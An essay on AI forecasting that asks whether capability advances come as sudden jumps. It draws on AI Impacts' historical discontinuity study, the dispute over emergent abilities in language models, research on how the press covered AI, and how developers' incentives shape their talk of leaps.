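AlphaGo, Mythos Preview and possibly Deep Blue were sudden advances, and all three came with much more computing power or a larger model. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on AI forecasting, notes that the jump from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of time. Results can improve steadily with effort and still jump over time if someone suddenly puts in more effort.

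Surprise inside a laboratory is better evidence of a jump than surprise outside it. ChatGPT's makers considered its abilities familiar, but Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step change before outsiders had seen any test results, and its later measurements supported the description.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Nine famous cases are a poor sample for judging how common jumps are. AI Impacts looked for jumps across the history of technology. It started with around ninety suggested examples of abrupt change, added more, and chose measures for which it could find historical data. This produced 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to the temperature of superconductors.

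Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred years. In 12 trends, a jump of at least a hundred years also departed clearly from a well-established trend. Ten events produced all of these jumps, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Such events accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average, even though the trends were chosen because they might jump.

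Besides chess ratings, the study's only other measure of AI was errors in image recognition, and it found no ten-year jump there either. This is surprising because many researchers date the rise of modern neural networks to AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. But AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results from that contest, so the earlier trend is poorly established.

Many of the jumps were narrower than people often assume. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but Grace found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper.

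Grace's team expected to find that penicillin had caused a sudden fall in American deaths from syphilis, but found none. On a tentative reading of the medical literature, penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it. It was far less unpleasant, so people were more likely to take it. Similarly, ChatGPT owed much of its effect to being easier to use than models of similar ability.

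Grace also noticed that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 single-feature measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This gives some reason to expect larger jumps in particular AI skills than in general ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in cybersecurity and five overall, which fits this pattern, but both estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

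A jump may also signal faster progress afterwards. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After a new kind of superconductor appeared in 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Mythos Preview is a counterexample so far, because Anthropic's index returned to its old pace afterwards.

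### What critics said

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often they occur. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to get a less biased estimate by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 of them had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24 per cent of the list, seemed big.

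These judgements mostly rest on reading each technology's Wikipedia entry. A commenter who wrote as one of AI Impacts' investigators replied that their study had covered eight of the same technologies. Sempere had classed seven of these as plausibly having big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. People who judge by a technology's reputation may therefore see too many jumps. But eight cases are very few, and AI Impacts' requirement of a clear earlier trend can exclude real jumps. For example, it did not count the fall in book prices after the invention of printing as a clear jump, because the earlier prices are too uncertain.

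Another commenter thought the exercise almost useless for judging the risks of AI. This commenter argued that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can find a smooth trend behind any event, and that an event can be sudden for most people even though a few specialists may have watched a number rise for years. As an example, the commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

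This is a good argument for judging social effects separately from capability, but trends are still useful. A chart of European shipping would have helped the Aztecs a great deal if they had also known what the ships could do.

Commenters also disagreed about GPT-3. One considered it continuous progress because OpenAI had spent more money to follow a known trend in how well models predict text. Another replied that a model could follow that trend and still jump in a more important ability, such as writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 had.

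### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps of this kind. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

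The most striking example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters, without a major change in design.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules explained part of the effect, because giving credit only for perfectly correct answers can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that small models assigned a higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance.

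Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made this their main explanation. Suppose that a model has to produce an answer of L words and gets each word right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, then

chance of a perfect answer = p^L

average number of wrong words = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of 20 words, this gives:

| Chance of getting each word right | Average number of wrong words | Chance of a perfect answer |
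|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily, but perfect answers are rare until the model gets about 90 per cent of words right. As that share rises to 99 per cent, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 12 to 82 per cent. A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model that gets 70 per cent of words right gives about one perfect answer in 1,250, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

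Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. Similarly, the jump in Mythos Preview's Firefox results shrinks if partial successes count.

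Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Later experiments support this view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at many points in training on multiple-choice exams, scoring them both by right answers and by the probability they gave to the right choice. Even with the probability score, which is continuous, performance turned sharply upwards once models reached a certain level of skill in predicting text.

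Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that combines the two views. They trained hundreds of copies of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random choices made at the start. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in its training and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. A developer who trained only one copy at each size could see either a sudden leap or a smooth line, depending on those random choices.

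The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created them. The researchers did find one abrupt change: no copy below a minimum size succeeded. But most copies succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the inner workings of small models during training, using ten copies of a model at each of five sizes. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. Each jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers transferred this attention pattern into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the missing skill.

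The models in both studies are far smaller than commercial ones. If the same thing happens in larger models, the date when a company's model acquires a skill depends partly on luck, as the date of a chess victory does. A company usually can't afford to train a very large model many times to check.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, asks whether an ability is still emergent if it looks sudden on one score and gradual on another. Either score may be the right one, depending on its use. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with one wrong digit, but someone forecasting the next model's performance should count how many digits are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a stricter definition, which counts an ability as emergent only if the larger model works in a qualitatively different way. According to *Understanding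 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, scoring rules explain some reported cases but not all, and researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

The debate is less relevant to ChatGPT than people sometimes assume. Wei and colleagues' paper is about what happens when models get larger, whereas ChatGPT was a conversational version of GPT-3.5. According to Jan Leike, programmers had already been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. *Emergence* (2025) nevertheless compares the surprise at ChatGPT's release to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and presents Wei and colleagues' paper as the rigorous version of that idea.

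### Thirty years of AI in the news

The longest study of AI in the press also found a sudden change that no famous milestone explains. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz found over 8,000 paragraphs on AI and paid three people to rate each one for relevance, optimism and particular hopes and fears.

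The share of articles that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't know why it rose. The rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists, but it began more than a year before Watson's broadcast. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2010s.

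Deep Blue's match affected what the newspaper associated with AI, since chess became one of the most characteristic keywords of its AI coverage in the late 1990s. A 1997 article combined the sudden and gradual accounts, reporting that pundits called the rematch "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence".

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers a much shorter period in more detail. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used a program to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning, and who or what played each part in it.

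Coverage of AI was already historically high before ChatGPT's launch, and it rose tenfold in the six months afterwards. The articles also mentioned experts and political leaders more often and associated AI more closely with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused all of these changes, because GPT-4 came out during the same six months and Google, which they used to find the articles, may favour recent ones. But a tenfold rise is hard to explain without the launch. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), a case study of higher education, also found significant hype in established news media at the time.

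Most of the earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review date the growth in AI coverage to between 2014 and 2016. One found that about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in the last year of that period. Another found that reporting in leading British and American outlets declined after 2018. Most of these studies found that coverage was positive overall but became slightly more negative over time.

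On this evidence, the tone of news coverage usually changes gradually over years, while the amount of coverage can rise quickly, with or without a famous event. ChatGPT is the exception, because both changed within months. None of this directly measures public opinion. Google searches for AI surged right after ChatGPT's launch, but people search for things they fear as well as things they like.

### Who gains from a leap

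Journalists need events, such as a match, a release or a crash, to have something to write about on a particular day. Another 40-point rise in a rating usually isn't enough. The reports that GPT-5 had hit a "wall" also described an event, in this case a sudden stop.

Reporters also rely on a small group of sources. One study in Ryazanov and colleagues' review covered 30 years of British and American reporting and found that the ten most cited AI experts took up 70 per cent of the space. It also found that reporters favoured industry experts over academics. The words companies choose are therefore likely to reach the public.

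Developers have reasons to speak of leaps when they are selling something or warning of danger, and of continuity when they are defending a release. The best way to test whether these reasons shape their statements is to compare statements by the same company, because its needs probably change faster than its beliefs about AI. In March 2025, OpenAI used the continuity of progress to defend its policy of releasing models. Five months later, when it was selling GPT-5, it announced "a significant leap". Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step change while explaining why it would restrict access, but its chief executive described an impressive model from DeepSeek as an expected point on a curve.

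DeepMind also changed how it described AlphaGo, from steady improvement in 2017 to the beginning of an era in 2026, when Hassabis could connect it to a Nobel Prize and to Gemini. Hindsight may explain this change just as well as self-interest does, since nobody in 2017 knew what would follow.

Other statements fit the pattern badly because their warnings didn't depend on a sudden leap. OpenAI called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" in the same announcement that warned that it could be misused. Pachocki asked for extreme caution in 2026 because he expected progress to continue on its present path.

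People at the same company also differ. Louis Gerstner promoted Deep Blue as the world's best chess player, while one of its programmers denied that it was an AI project. In September 2026, OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" three days before its chief scientist published his account of more continuous progress. Executives generally spoke more dramatically than engineers, but David Ferrucci was modest about Watson in print and much less so when recruiting scientists.

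The press doesn't always present AI milestones as sudden. In 1996, the *New York Times* put Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov on an inside page. In 2025, several columnists rejected the talk of a Sputnik moment, and in 2026 Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's progress in mathematics had not come out of nowhere. The idea that coding agents had reached a turning point spread largely through programmers' accounts of their own work.

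It can also be too easy to explain a company's statements by its incentives. If a company may speak of leaps to sell or to warn, and of continuity to defend itself or belittle a rival, almost anything it says will fit. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative, but they are hard to identify. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was probably "a one-time event". That conclusion doesn't help promote its next model, but it also suited the company, because a lasting acceleration could have meant crossing a threshold in its own safety policy.
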